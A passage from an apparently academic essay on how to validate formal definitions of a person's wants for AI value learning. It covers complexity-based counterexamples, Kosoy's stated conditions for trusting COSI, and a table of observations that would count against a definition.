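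That works only if we know what each part of the program represents. A programmer might have labelled a variable "chance of winning", but nobody has labelled the parts of a brain. De Font-Reaulx cites neuroscience research as evidence that the brain calculates expected value in a common currency. To identify that currency, researchers would probably look for brain activity that rises with whatever people choose. In the smoker, this activity might be strongest when she is in front of the kiosk. It would measure what Berridge calls decision utility, so researchers would still have to show that this is what she wants. Brain data would be more useful for distinguishing mechanisms, for example by showing whether a cue makes her start reaching for a cigarette before she has considered whether to smoke.

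### Changing the formalism

Researchers can test a definition's stability without observing anybody, by changing arbitrary parts of the mathematics. For example, switching to a different programming language could reverse the agency measure's result on why the animal never crosses water. If such changes alter what an AI would do for a person, the utility function that the definition assigns to that person depends partly on the formalism.

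A stable answer can still be wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann consider measures of complexity that add the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. Under these measures, the account on which the smoker wants nothing is still among the simplest. The accounts on which she wants, or hates, exactly what she does are too, provided that the planner can read the program that computes the reward. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three accounts, but an account that applies one of them in half of all situations and another in the rest could still meet the requirement. A designer who adds a rule to exclude known counterexamples should therefore expect new ones.

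Stability over time doesn't always support a definition, because a person can change. Cronbach and Meehl note that stability may count for or against a test, depending on the theory behind the test. A measure of the smoker's craving should change between the kiosk and a calm evening. A measure of what she wants from her life probably shouldn't, though it might if she had a child.

### Kosoy's conditions for trusting COSI

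*The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)* prompted Kosoy to set out what it would take to trust computational superimitation (COSI). The essay casts doubt on whether anyone could be certain of having found the right mathematical specification, because unforeseen philosophical confusions could undermine the reasoning. It argues that almost no mathematical object of manageable size perfectly matches humans, and that few people understand COSI's assumptions well enough to question them. It also expresses the hope that COSI's developers won't decide on their own that they have solved the problem and build a superintelligent AI.

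Kosoy replied in 2026 that the aim is indeed to build one based on COSI or a later version of it, but only when the theory is much more developed and has met these conditions:

- The assumptions have come down, as far as possible, to a simple and intuitive core.
- Researchers have worked out the consequences in detail and found that they add up to a coherent and convincing view.
- The assumptions connect with knowledge in other fields, such as physics, cognitive science and evolutionary biology.
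- Researchers have built scaled-down models and studied them with interpretability tools, which reveal what is going on inside an AI, and these tools also come out of the theory.

The first two conditions mainly test whether the theory is coherent, but working out its consequences can also show that it fails to capture what people want. For example, the monotonicity principle conflicted with what most people want, and Kosoy then looked for a version of formal computational realism without it. This is a small-scale case of construct validation, with ordinary values as part of the network.

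Research in cognitive science could test whether people resemble the agents in the theory, for instance whether they treat the results of their own thinking as evidence. Evolutionary biology might explain why humans pursue goals at all, but a definition that fits evolution too closely might identify reproductive success as what the person wants, as Christiano feared. Physics is more relevant to whether the AI can find its user than to what the user wants.

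If the scaled-down models used an artificial user, researchers would know the right answer and could check whether the AI found it, as in any recovery test. They would again have no trusted answer to check against if the user were human. The interpretability tools could show whether the AI was pursuing the function it had inferred. But if the theory's concept of an agent is wrong, tools based on the same theory may share the error, so tools that aren't based on it would provide a more independent check.

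The four conditions don't include the user's endorsement or the cases where definitions are most likely to go wrong, such as addiction and weakness of will. A convincing view of agency would have to cover them, and Kosoy could reasonably include them among the consequences to work out. Kosoy thinks waiting for stronger validation is infeasible because other projects are about to produce unaligned superintelligence and refuse to coordinate on a pause. Kosoy welcomes criticism and would support a global moratorium that also applied to COSI, but without one won't commit to waiting for academic consensus. This argument about the risk of delay doesn't make the definition any more likely to be right.

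### What would count against a definition

A definition's designers could commit in advance to counting certain observations as evidence against it. They could explain away any one of the observations below, but such excuses become less believable as they accumulate.

| Observation | Why it counts against the definition | Possible excuse |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't recover the goal that programmers gave an artificial agent | The right answer is known | The agent pursued its goal too poorly to reveal it |
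| It confidently assigns a goal to an agent built without one | It finds wants where there are none | The designers gave the agent a goal by accident |
| A person loses interest in a means that no longer works, but her utility function still values it | It mistakes means for ends | The news also changed her values |
| It ranks one option above another that she chooses in every situation | It overrules all her choices between them | She misunderstands the options every time |
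| Judges from different cultures agree that an act was a lapse, but the function treats it as her aim | It conflicts with widely shared assumptions about error | The judges share a prejudice, as Huck's neighbours did |
| She repeatedly prefers a rival definition's answer without knowing which is which | She doesn't endorse the result | The rival flatters her |
| It matches people's answers only after they have learned to answer as it assumes | The training may have produced the agreement | The training helped them express what they already wanted |
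| A different programming language changes what the AI would do for her | The result depends on an arbitrary choice | She is genuinely undecided between the two answers |
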